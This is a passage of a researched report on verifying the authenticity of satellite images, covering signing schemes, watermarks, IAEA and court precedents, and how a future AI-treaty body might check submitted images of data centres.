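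The unit would not detect a decoy on the ground or interference with its connection to the sensor. Someone who controlled that connection could feed in invented frames and have them signed. Crosby and Brenning therefore suggest shining a coded pattern of light at the satellite from a known place and looking for it in the signed picture. If the pattern is there, the camera was looking at the ground. To check that the unit is in orbit and not in a laboratory, an operator sends it a random number and requires a signed reply in less time than the satellite would need to relay the request elsewhere.

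A thief who copied the private key could sign false pictures anywhere. As a partial defense, the unit links its pictures in a chain by putting each one's hash into the metadata of the next. A false picture would probably not fit.

The bigger difficulty is that suppliers have to process raw frames, and any processing breaks the signature. Toomey and Crosby (2022), in *A Step Toward Working with Untrusted Ground Stations*, showed that a recipient can sometimes undo the processing. In their example, software corrects three raw brightness values, 1, 2 and 3, by multiplying each by 10 and adding 5, 1 and 7 respectively, which gives 15, 21 and 37. A recipient who knows the corrections can reverse them to recover the raw values, then check the satellite's signature without receiving the raw image. The demonstration used an already processed SkySat picture in place of raw data. The method can't undo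 orthorectification or lossy compression, which discard the original values, so it doesn't work for most map-ready pictures.

Apple has a different solution for iPhone photographs, described in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026). The phone's sensor signs the raw frame, and the phone uploads it to Apple's servers. Software there checks the signature, converts the frame to a JPEG and gets a new signature for it. The server also proves which version of the software it is running. A satellite company could process its images in a similar way.

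However, you can know which program ran without knowing what it does. Husain and Nguyen built a simplified imitation of Apple's system with two approved programs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures, but one secretly kept enough data to reconstruct a small version of the photograph. Their concern was privacy, and they found no evidence that Apple does this. With satellite images, an approved program could erase buildings at certain coordinates. Someone with the signed raw frame could expose this by processing the frame independently.

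A supplier could instead sign images when they arrive at the ground station. That would expose later changes to the raw data, but it would miss changes made on the satellite and false signals sent to the antenna. In an attack like the one *Firefly* examined, the station would sign the attacker's fake fire data along with the real readings.

The simplest option is to sign the finished product, because the customer then receives exactly the file that the supplier signed. However, the signature would not reveal any earlier changes to the image, including edits by an employee. If AeroGRID had signed its picture of Volkel Air Base on release, the picture would have had a valid signature despite its fake trees.

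### What operates today

The best working example is the Traceability Service for Europe's free Sentinel images. According to the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2024), the official portal for these images, the service keeps signed records called traces. Data producers and archives register a trace when they create, copy or delete a product, or mark it as obsolete. Each trace contains a hash of the product. Creation traces can also contain hashes of individual image files, so someone who has only one color band can still check it. Anyone can search the traces by product name or hash without logging in.

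Suppose a host state erases a new hall from a Sentinel-2 product and submits the altered file. If the portal holds a trace for that product, the file's hash won't match the one in the trace, and the investigator can download the original and see the hall. This takes minutes and doesn't require an image from another day.

The service can't prove that a product was accurate when the producer registered it. A trace can name the less processed product an image came from, but outsiders can't download Sentinel-2's raw data to check the first processing steps. The portal also supplies the certificates that producers use to sign, so users have to trust the people who run it. A screenshot won't match any trace, even if nobody has altered the image.

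Commercial suppliers seem to depend mostly on metadata, reputation and custody records, which document an image's path from order to delivery. None of the large optical suppliers appears to advertise a cryptographic signature on every image. Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews that an intact chain of custody shows that "nobody outside the organization could have touched an image", but this does not rule out tampering by people inside the organization. Leading suppliers also forbid customers to resell images, partly to protect this chain. A picture that arrives from an activist group has left the supplier's custody, so the investigator should get another copy from the supplier.

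The most widely adopted standard for ordinary photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Its "content credentials" are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. C2PA (2025) describes the system as opt-in. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) report in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that recent cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon support it. They warn that valid credentials don't prove that the content is true, and that a camera working offline needs secure hardware to make its credentials trustworthy.

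A satellite company could attach content credentials to the pictures it releases. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), says the approach could apply directly to satellite images. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense recommends credentials for uses well beyond photojournalism, though it acknowledges that the standards are new. But Toomey and Crosby note that an editor could record one change and make another. A recipient without the original would struggle to notice if a step recorded as "color correction" had also removed a cooler.

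Several other systems are pilots or development projects. ESA's *EO data provenance with KSI blockchain* (2020) describes a prototype that recorded the hashes of satellite products and when the products existed. Guardtime, which developed KSI, says a long-term archive of space data now uses its product. ESA also describes SITH, a project to sign data at every step from its origin to the final product. Churchyard's *Testbed-20* reports nine experiments in which two systems for certifying geographic data exchanged records with each other and with other software.

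| System | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus Traceability Service | Signed hashes of Sentinel products | Operating |
| Capella's digest file | Hashes, with no key described | Operating |
| C2PA content credentials | Signed history of a media file | Operating in cameras and editing software; proposed for satellite images |
| ESA's blockchain system | Hashes with times | Prototype in 2020; the vendor reports use in an archive |
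| SITH | Signatures at each processing step | Development project |
| Testbed-20 | Certificates for geographic data | Pilot |
| Crosby and Brenning's signing unit | Signatures at the sensor | Design, with a prototype flight planned for early 2023 |

### When a government controls the key

A government could order a company to erase a hall from a picture and sign the result. The signature would be valid even though the picture was false. Vantor works closely with the US government, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A rival state could reasonably distrust its signature for that reason, although the relationship isn't evidence that Vantor would sign a forgery.

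The signature would still have some value because it ties the company to that version of the picture. If another supplier's image later showed the hall, the company could not blame an impostor without admitting it had lost control of its key.

Publishing hashes early would help more. Suppose the company posts the hash of every image on the day it is taken, in a public record that neither it nor its government can alter. If the government had a hall erased from the archive six months later, the edited image would no longer match the published hash. To avoid the mismatch, it would have to order the edit on the day the image was taken, before anyone knew the picture would matter. If each entry also included the hash of the previous image, as in Crosby and Brenning's design, outsiders could see that a withheld image existed. This would not stop a government that planned the deception in advance.

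Crosby and Brenning want an independent organization, possibly a standards laboratory, to build and inspect the signing hardware. But a laboratory's ties to its government can make other countries doubt its neutrality. Crosby and Brenning work at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the American nuclear weapons complex, and China would be unlikely to accept a Sandia seal as neutral. Both sides would more easily accept a sensor under joint control.

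### Marking synthetic images instead

AI companies can mark the images they generate so that nobody has to mark the genuine ones. Google's SynthID, the watermark found in the Bahrain and Kuwait fakes, consists of small changes to the pixels. By May 2026, Google said it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos this way (Tech Newsday, *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make their output detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible.

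Google relied on its SynthID watermark for the image generator that it briefly added to Google Earth in July 2026. A user described a change in words, and the tool redrew the current view. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) promoted the tool on Google's behalf, suggesting that teachers could show students Pompeii before the eruption, architects could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops, and homeowners could see a planned cabin in its actual landscape. These uses are reasonable, but they depend on the generated picture matching the real place, and forgers need that same match.

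Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)* stated that generated images would carry both visible and invisible watermarks. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, contradicted this and reported that the images had only invisible marks. Although users could take screenshots, Google's documentation stated that they could not directly download the images or share them outside Google Earth.

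Google also said it blocked harmful topics. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for scenes including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), he said that "nothing was refused". NPR's reporter made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol under water. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) describes adding craters to an image of an American air base.

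Google responded that anyone with doubts could check for the watermark with its Gemini app or Lens search tool. Within hours, researchers showed that this check was unreliable. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports failures in tests by van Ess and BBC Verify. The Federation of American Scientists objected that even a working check would leave verification to users, and that someone who comes across a dramatic picture is unlikely to check it.

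anlen and Gregory (2026), in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, called watermarking useful but inadequate, because people crop, compress and repost pictures within minutes. They acknowledged that forgers could get similar results with other tools. Their main objection was that Google had put a generator inside a reference that investigators use to expose fakes.

Google withdrew the tool a day after launch. It said that geospatial professionals had found it useful and that the generated images were never visible to other people in the main Google Earth. That means the tool didn't contaminate the reference images. A popular open-source account on X declared "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite images, which seems exaggerated for a tool that lasted about a day, especially since someone had already faked the damage in Bahrain without it.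 Still, the tool made such fakes much quicker to produce, and the publicity added to the liar's dividend.

A forger can also choose a model without SynthID, since such marks are specific to particular companies' models (ADM+S Centre, *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*). Glaser (2023) argued in *Deepfake Geospatial Information* that marking synthetic media is easy but doesn't address important concerns about misinformation, and that ideally all authentic media would carry a mark. Young and colleagues expect state attackers to be able to defeat even the best signed metadata and watermarks.

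### What a missing mark means

A valid signature from a trustworthy supplier supports an image's authenticity and a watermark from an AI tool counts against it, but neither is conclusive. Someone may have used AI to sharpen a real photograph, as with the hangar at Bholari, and Young and colleagues warn that attackers can add a watermark to genuine media to discredit it. An investigator who finds a watermark should therefore try to obtain the original picture and see what changed.

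A missing mark is much less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted images are fake, and none of the fakes has a valid signature.

| Situation | Images without the mark | Fakes among them | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers sign 2% of genuine images | 982 | 100 | 10.2% |
| Suppliers sign 95% of genuine images | 145 | 100 | 69% |
| 30% of fakes carry a detectable watermark, and no genuine images do | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |

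When few suppliers sign their images, a missing signature raises the chance of forgery only from 10% to 10.2%. A missing watermark lowers it from 10% to 7.2%. That drop is too large if the suspected forger is a state, because a state would presumably avoid tools that leave a watermark.

These figures would differ by supplier. If a supplier signs everything it releases, an original file without its signature is suspicious, even if the rest of the industry signs nothing. An investigator could already question a supposedly recent Sentinel-2 product that has no matching trace. A missing signature or trace means little for a screenshot, or for a picture from a company that doesn't sign its images.

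## How inspectorates and courts have handled images from interested parties

For decades, inspectors and judges have weighed overhead images from governments with a stake in the outcome, usually with no signature to check. Often they never received the original files and had to find other grounds for trusting or doubting the images. The best-documented cases come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that states don't divert material to weapons.

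### What the IAEA can use

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the IAEA's information into three streams: what a state reports about itself, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including what states volunteer about one another. Analysts compare the streams, so an accusation from a rival state has to fit with the other two. Under the agency's founding statute, members should share information they judge helpful.

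An outside tip can also lead to an inspection. Under the standard agreement, the agency may request a special inspection if the information the state has provided, including its explanations, isn't enough for the agency to do its job. If the state still refuses access after the two sides consult, as they must, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. The Board can't physically force entry, but it can report a refusal to the UN Security Council.

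The agency has had its own satellite image analysts since the early 2000s, and they mostly use commercial images. In 1993 no company sold images as sharp as those from American spy satellites, so the agency depended on governments for images that sharp.

### Yongbyon, 1993

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first list of nuclear material and facilities. The country said it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, apart from a tiny experiment in the 1970s. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from the process, and the two didn't match, which implied that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown them. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs.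 The analysis couldn't show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

The agency therefore had a reason to look for hidden waste before it relied on any satellite picture. Waste is also much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste.

A "third party" then supplied information about possible waste sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear center. The third party was the United States, according to *Presentations by David Albright*, a record of talks by a physicist who studies nuclear programs. Agency officials visited two suspected sites in September 1992. They ruled out one as unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, they found a one-story building containing some military equipment.

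Satellite pictures taken during that building's construction showed a lower story, which landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested a nuclear waste store. Other pictures from fall 1992 showed a second location being covered with earth, where somebody had removed the access road and planted trees and shrubs. The layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the agency already knew about. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the two places as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

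Although a site visit is usually the best check on a satellite picture, the older pictures in this case showed that the visit had been incomplete. The officials had correctly described everything they could see, but they needed to go back, get below the floor and take samples.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea refused access, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that a military label doesn't exempt a site from inspection, and that it couldn't ignore the information because the mismatched samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's list. It also offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets.

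At a closed meeting in February 1993, the agency's staff showed the Board the pictures. According to a recollection published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, this was the agency's first presentation of this kind, and the pictures were enough to win the Board's approval for a special inspection. On February 25 the Board adopted a resolution, without a vote, calling for access to both sites. North Korea announced on March 12 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accused agency officials of acting on "intelligence information" fabricated by the United States.

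That accusation was too vague to test. The letters published with the report don't identify a wrong shadow, a false date or a feature that didn't exist. North Korea had a reasonable complaint about the source, since the United States was its enemy and had chosen which pictures to hand over. But the request for samples largely addressed this complaint. If the pictures were fakes, inspectors who dug at the two sites would have found no waste, and the United States would have been embarrassed in front of the Board.

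On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing access and reported it to the Security Council. The Board didn't find that either site contained waste, so it didn't have to decide whether every detail of the pictures was right. North Korea never let inspectors sample the two sites, according to 38 North, and their contents remain unconfirmed.

### Dair Alzour, 2007 to 2026

Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria on September 6, 2007. In April 2008 the United States publicly described it as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria called it a military building with no nuclear role.

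The IAEA had learned of the accusation months after the bombing, when there was little left to inspect. In its first report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), it wrote that the bombing and the delay had "severely hampered" its work. It reused the title for its later reports.

Investigators looked for pictures that didn't come from the accusers. Satellite images showed that construction had begun between April 26 and August 4, 2001, and had continued until August 2007. But the agency couldn't find any sharp commercial images from the weeks after the attack. The first one it obtained was taken on October 24, 48 days after it, when Syria had already cleared and leveled much of the site. For the period in between, the agency had to use images from member states, so the most useful pictures for seeing inside the ruined building came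 only from governments. Ynetnews reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, called the gap in commercial images "regrettable, and indeed baffling".

Those pictures, together with images from before the attack, suggested underground levels and a containment structure about the size and shape of the shielding around a reactor. The building was large enough for the reactor the accusers had described, but the 2008 report acknowledged that it could have had another purpose.

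Inspectors visited on June 23, 2008. Syria had argued that the area lacked the electricity and treated water that a reactor needs. The inspectors found pumps big enough to cool a reactor of the alleged size (25 megawatts of heat) and enough electricity to run them. Their environmental samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium.

Syria said that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It also pointed out that one sample contained three particles, while four others taken within 30 meters contained none. The missile explanation was worth checking because Israel, which had bombed the building, had an interest in what inspectors found there. The agency asked Israel about its weapons, and Israel replied only that it could not have been the source. According to the IAEA's February 2009 report, laboratory analysis showed that the particles' composition and shape didn't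 match what uranium munitions would leave, so there was a "low probability" that missiles had brought them. The uranium was also of a type not in Syria's declared stock.

On May 2, 2008, the agency asked to visit three other places that member states had said were connected to Dair Alzour. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers there shortly afterward. The timing gave the agency another reason for suspicion, but it acknowledged that the work might be unrelated and asked Syria to explain it.

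### Letting the accused state see the pictures

The agency needed permission from the governments that had supplied the images before it could share them with Syria. By late November 2008 it had permission to show Syria pictures taken shortly after the bombing, according to AFP's *IAEA to confront Syria with imagery of suspect site soon* (2008), which doesn't identify the governments. By June 2009 the agency was offering to share all of its own satellite images and those from other member states, according to the IAEA's report of that month. Syria declined, and the IAEA's November *Report by the Director General* (2009) records that Syria had again refused to discuss the images.

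In its letters to the agency, Syria mostly disputed what the building was for and whether the agency's statements were correct. It declined a chance to examine the pictures and point out any forged details. Its refusal doesn't prove that the pictures were accurate, and Syria may have feared that any discussion would reveal military secrets. But the offer made it harder for Syria to complain that the agency had relied on secret evidence.

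The agency waited until May 2011 to state its conclusion. In a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, Director General Yukiya Amano said the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and that this was the best assessment possible from all the information the agency had. On June 9 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its agreement.

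Inspectors settled the question only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities let them in. On August 29, 2026, they watched an excavation at Dair Alzour and confirmed that the newly exposed cooling system was consistent with a reactor. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the agency as reporting that it could now establish that Syria had failed to declare nuclear material, facilities and activities. The agency also linked the three other places to the reactor, one of them through work on nuclear fuel.

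Syria's new government had meanwhile told the IAEA about a site the agency hadn't known of. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Satellite images would not have shown the metal, which was behind walls that inspectors had to "tear down", according to Director General Rafael Grossi in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

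The 2026 findings strongly support the agency's reading of the images, but they don't authenticate each picture the accusers supplied. One successful case also doesn't show how often such accusations are right. At Yongbyon, one of the first two suspected sites turned out to be innocent.

A clearer failure involved Iraq. On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite pictures of a munitions depot and said Iraq had cleared out chemical weapons before inspectors arrived. Nine days later, Blix, who by then led the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, told the council that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of chemical weapons. The captions were wrong, though there is no good reason to think the pictures were forged.

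### Open Skies

Before any accusation arose, members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed on how to take the images. The treaty, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, allows members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. It protects the images at each stage.

1. The members agree on the sensors. Cameras may show detail no finer than 30 cm, and radar no finer than 3 m. All members must be able to buy the equipment, so nobody has to trust a secret device.
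2. Before an aircraft enters service, other members can inspect it and its sensors. Test flights over marked targets establish the lowest height at which a camera may operate without exceeding the limit.
3. Before a mission, the observed state can check that the aircraft and sensors still match the certified ones. It can also insist on providing the aircraft itself.
4. Representatives of both states are on board during the flight. If the observed state provides the aircraft, the observing state's team watches how the crew operates the sensors.
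5. Afterward, both sides can monitor the processing of the film. The observed state receives a copy, and any other member can buy one.

A forger would have to get past the other side's inspectors, and the altered picture would then have to match copies held by other governments. Both sides know which sensor took the picture, and when and where, but they can still disagree about what it shows.

The observed state also has time to prepare. It gets at least 72 hours' notice of the observers' arrival and sees the flight plan at least 24 hours before takeoff. That is enough time to move trucks into a shed or put out a decoy, but not to hide a large building.

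Certification could become political. In September 2018 the United States refused to approve the digital cameras on a new Russian aircraft, then approved them later that month. The United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty stayed in force among the remaining members, most of them European, but they can no longer use it to fly over either country.

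### Courts

Courts rarely control how an image is taken. Lawyers submit pictures that someone else made, often for another purpose, and judges decide whether to admit them and how much weight to give them.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published in 2020 by the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets out good practice for material found online. It has no legal force, and courts can admit evidence that does not meet its standards. An investigator who finds a satellite picture on social media should save the page, its address, the file and any metadata, and record who collected them and when. The investigator should then compute a hash, store an untouched copy and work on a duplicate.

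The hash can reveal only changes made after collection. Under the protocol, investigators therefore also examine the source (who posted the picture, and whether that person could have had it), the technical data in the file, and the content, including landmarks, shadows and weather.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general accused of genocide over the killing of thousands of men and boys from Srebrenica in July 1995. The United States gave prosecutors aerial images of recently disturbed ground, including likely mass graves, and later images showed signs that people had dug some of the graves up again. These images were harder for the judges to assess because the United States supplied them under a confidentiality rule and on the condition that nobody discuss in court how its systems had collected or analyzed them.

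Tolimir objected that there was no evidence of where the images came from, how they had been made or edited, or whether the prosecution had received them in their original form. The objections were sensible, and the defense couldn't get answers from the people who knew. The judges nevertheless accepted the images as reliable in their December 2012 judgment, which convicted Tolimir and sentenced him to life in prison. The judges relied on testimony from investigators who had used the images and on other evidence that supported them. Investigators had dug at places marked on the images and found bodies.

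The excavations are good evidence that the images showed the right places, but weaker evidence that the images were dated correctly. The prosecution needed those dates to show when the perpetrators had dug the graves and later moved the bodies. Finding a body doesn't show whether a picture of the soil above it was taken in September or October, so judges had to trust the dates the Americans gave or look to witnesses and documents.

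### How the arrangements differ

| | Yongbyon | Dair Alzour | Open Skies | Tolimir trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the sensor? | The United States | Accusing states; the agency also used commercial images | The members, within agreed limits | The United States |
| Who held the original? | Presumably the United States | The states and companies that supplied the images | The observing state, with copies for other members | The United States |
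| Who could reply? | North Korea, by letter and before the Board | Syria, which declined to view the images | The observed state, present throughout | The defense, but not about the American systems |
| What supported the images? | Mismatched plutonium and waste samples | Uranium particles, cooling capacity and a site visit | Shared control of the flight | Excavated graves and testimony |

Open Skies is the only one of the four that gives the accused state real control over the evidence, and it requires that state's cooperation for every flight. The other three worked without it, but investigators needed their own physical evidence. At Yongbyon and Dair Alzour the agency took the samples itself, so the accuser could have altered both the picture and the laboratory result only by tampering at the site.

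The institutions also needed the images to prove different things. The IAEA's Board needed only a good reason to request access to Yongbyon, whereas its 2011 finding against Syria required a judgment about what a destroyed building had been. A picture of uncertain origin can reasonably justify an inspection, since a false alarm means only a visit and perhaps some lost secrecy for the host state. A finding of guilt does far more damage if the picture is wrong. In Syria, the agency took three years to get from the first accusation to a finding, and another fifteen to see the underground cooling system.

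## How an AI verification body could treat submitted images of data centers

No international body regulates AI (Krawec, 2026), so nobody has the job of judging an image submitted as evidence that a state has broken an AI agreement. But researchers have published detailed proposals for how verification might work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, six of which include satellite surveillance.

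### What the proposals say about satellite images

A verification body would use the images mainly to find undeclared data centers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, count satellite images among the methods a state can use without permission from the state it is monitoring. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect such methods to make it harder for a state to get away with an incomplete declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining overhead images with inspections of suspicious sites.

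Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade each of their ten methods. A state could hide a data center from satellites by building it underground or concealing its cooling, for example by pumping the heat into a large body of water. The list includes doctored logs and chips that report a false location, but not doctored images. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one check on future AI agreements, but its study of data centers doesn't discuss falsified images either. This is probably because a state has little reason to doubt pictures from its own satellites, and the difficulty starts when it has to convince other states that they are real.

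In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rather track AI chips from the factory onward than rely on spotting data centers. They point out that a violator could split a large training run among 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia). Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site that size. The 2025 version of their report adds that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. If a body could account for nearly every chip, disputed images would matter much less, but Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data center construction.

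*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large AI training runs. States would pass what they learn, including satellite intelligence, to a technical body. Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. An executive council would then ask for more information, propose the inspection or drop the matter. An inspection would require "credible information" and a consensus of the council. The articles on inspections and disputes include no procedure for authenticating an image.

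### What a picture of a data center can show

At 50 cm per pixel or better, an analyst can usually pick out the main hall, which is typically the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. Substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment are often visible too. A warehouse can be as large, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead of this equipment.

Counting a data center's coolers gives a rough estimate of how much power it can use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this method put xAI's Colossus data center at 200 to 500 MW, and its published capacity was 300 MW. Images taken during construction can also show the planned layout of the computer rows.

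Overhead images don't show which chips a data center contains or what they are computing, so a hall full of AI chips can look like one that stores bank records. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work, though that share has presumably fallen since.

Small sites are also hard to recognize as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs are less noticeable at smaller sites.

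| Size, in H100s or equivalent | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Rarely on a building this small (about 2,000 square meters) |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12 m container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

In one test, software found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

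Thermal images could help distinguish a working data center from a decoy, because a running data center gives off heat day and night, while empty metal boxes on a roof would not. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 m. The Federation of American Scientists suggests such images as a subject for further research, so their value for this purpose is still mostly a guess.

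Satellites are most useful while a site is under construction. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied the extreme case of a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Its heat would rarely show at the surface, but one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, which outsiders can track, would have to lay its power cable. They think a violator would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land. A picture of undisturbed ground is therefore weak evidence that nothing is underneath, unless it belongs to a series covering the years when any digging would have happened.

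### Four ways a submitted image could mislead

A rival state might invent a hidden site because, under the draft treaty, the council could respond to a violation by calling for sanctions or making the host state give up hardware. Even a failed accusation might get inspectors into a military base that the rival was curious about. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so an ally of the host state could also make false accusations to use them up on harmless buildings.

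A careful rival faking a data center would be more likely to edit coolers onto the roof of a real warehouse in an image, or put a false caption on an unedited picture, than to draw a large hall in an empty field. Free satellite images would soon expose the invented hall. The rival could also claim that the computers were underground, which is much harder to disprove.

A host state has the opposite motive, to make its site look smaller than it is. It could leave the hall in the picture and erase half the coolers, which would roughly halve an estimate of the site's power. It could also submit an old picture from before an expansion. The Federation of American Scientists worries that governments might ask mapping platforms and image companies under their influence to retouch images of a site so that it no longer looks suspicious. When the Russian mapping service Yandex blurred more than 300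 military sites in Israel and Turkey, the blurs revealed where the sites were. Covering a site with realistic fake trees would be much harder to notice than blurring it.

Activists may send false pictures in good or bad faith. An honest group might repost a picture with the wrong date, or sharpen it with AI software that adds coolers the camera never recorded. A dishonest group might add gas turbines to a picture to stop a project it opposes. Either group may have only a copy from social media and not know who took the original. A verification body would still need to consider activists' pictures, because they can reveal equipment that would otherwise be missed. For example, the photographs that exposed the extra turbines at Colossus came from a flight someone had commissioned to look for them.

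Finally, a violator can call a true image fake. This takes almost no effort and may delay an inspection while others investigate. The violator could raise technical objections, as Russia's supporters did about the shadows in images of Bucha, or publish a competing picture without the hall. The Federation of American Scientists imagines a government that bombs a school and then generates a satellite image in which the school still stands.

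### A procedure for checking an image

The procedure below is mostly inference. The draft treaty provides for a reply from the host state and for an inspection, and some of the other steps have precedents in past investigations.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Get the original product and order record | Precedent: MH17 investigators asked Russia for its original files |
| 2. Confirm the image with the supplier | Inference |
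| 3. Order new images discreetly | Inference |
| 4. Run physical and software checks | Precedent for the physical checks, controlled tests for the software |
| 5. Let the host state reply | Draft treaty; the IAEA's offer to show Syria its images |
| 6. Grade the result | Inference |
| 7. Seek an inspection | Draft treaty; the IAEA's request at Yongbyon |

The body should first ask for the image exactly as the supplier delivered it, with its metadata and the order record. Traces of editing survive best in that file, and the order record should contain a catalog number that the supplier can look up. For a picture taken from an aircraft, the body should ask for the camera's original files and the flight record. It should also store an untouched copy and its hash, as the Berkeley Protocol advises. If an activist has only a screenshot, the body can use it as a tip about where to look, but shouldn't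 treat it as evidence of what is there.

Next, the body should ask the supplier for another copy, using contact details it finds for itself, because a forger can print a false telephone number on an invoice. If the two copies match, nobody has edited the submitted file since the supplier released it. If the supplier has no record of the image, the body should ask which images the supplier's records leave out.

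The body should then order new pictures of the site without revealing why it wants them. A supplier that knew the reason might tell its government, which could block the order or warn the host state. The best disguise would be a standing order for monthly pictures of every known large data center and a random selection of factories and warehouses, because one extra site would then attract little attention. The standing order would also give the body its own dated pictures from before any dispute began. Without one, the body could include the site in a list of ten or buy pictures of a much larger area than it needs. It should also use suppliers in rival countries, so that no single government controls all the pictures.

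The draft treaty's dispute procedure would make this secrecy difficult, because the accuser has to notify the host state and the council at the same time. An accuser could avoid the problem by first passing the image to the technical body as intelligence. The body would then have time to order pictures before the host state knew that anyone was interested.

Meanwhile, analysts examining the submitted image should start with checks that anyone can repeat, such as whether the roads match a map, whether the shadows fit the stated time and whether the satellite was in position. The host state can redo these checks and point out mistakes. Analysts should then use detectors and localizers to decide which parts need a closer look, because these tools raise too many false alarms to prove anything alone. The analysts shouldn't know who submitted the image, since people find faults more easily in evidence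 from a state they distrust. Having two teams work separately would also help, since disagreements like the one over the clouds in the MH17 picture show which interpretations are uncertain.

Analysts also have to check whether the caption is accurate. If it claims to show a 100 MW hall, they should look for a large power supply and a way to remove heat, because a hall that size needs both. If they can't find a substation, they should ask about it before drawing conclusions, because the cables may be underground. The same applies to cooling equipment, which isn't clearly visible at some of Amazon's data centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

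The host state should then see the images and the analysts' reasons. The draft treaty would give it 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to respond. The state may have an innocent explanation that outsiders could not know, such as that the building is a cold store, and it can support this with permits, electricity bills or an invitation to visit. If it says the picture is fake, the body should ask exactly what is wrong with it. The body should check a specific complaint, such as that one shadow points the wrong way, but an unsupported denial shouldn't change the assessment. The body also shouldn't treat a weak reply as proof of guilt, because a state that has no hidden site may struggle to prove it. Harack and colleagues list the unequal burden of proving a negative among the challenges of verification.

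The body should grade the result instead of declaring the image real or fake, because the council needs to know how much it can rely on the image.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The supplier's copy matches, and an independent image shows the same hall | Seek an inspection to find out what the hall contains |
| Probable | The supplier's copy matches, but no second image exists yet | Order more images, or seek an inspection if waiting is dangerous |
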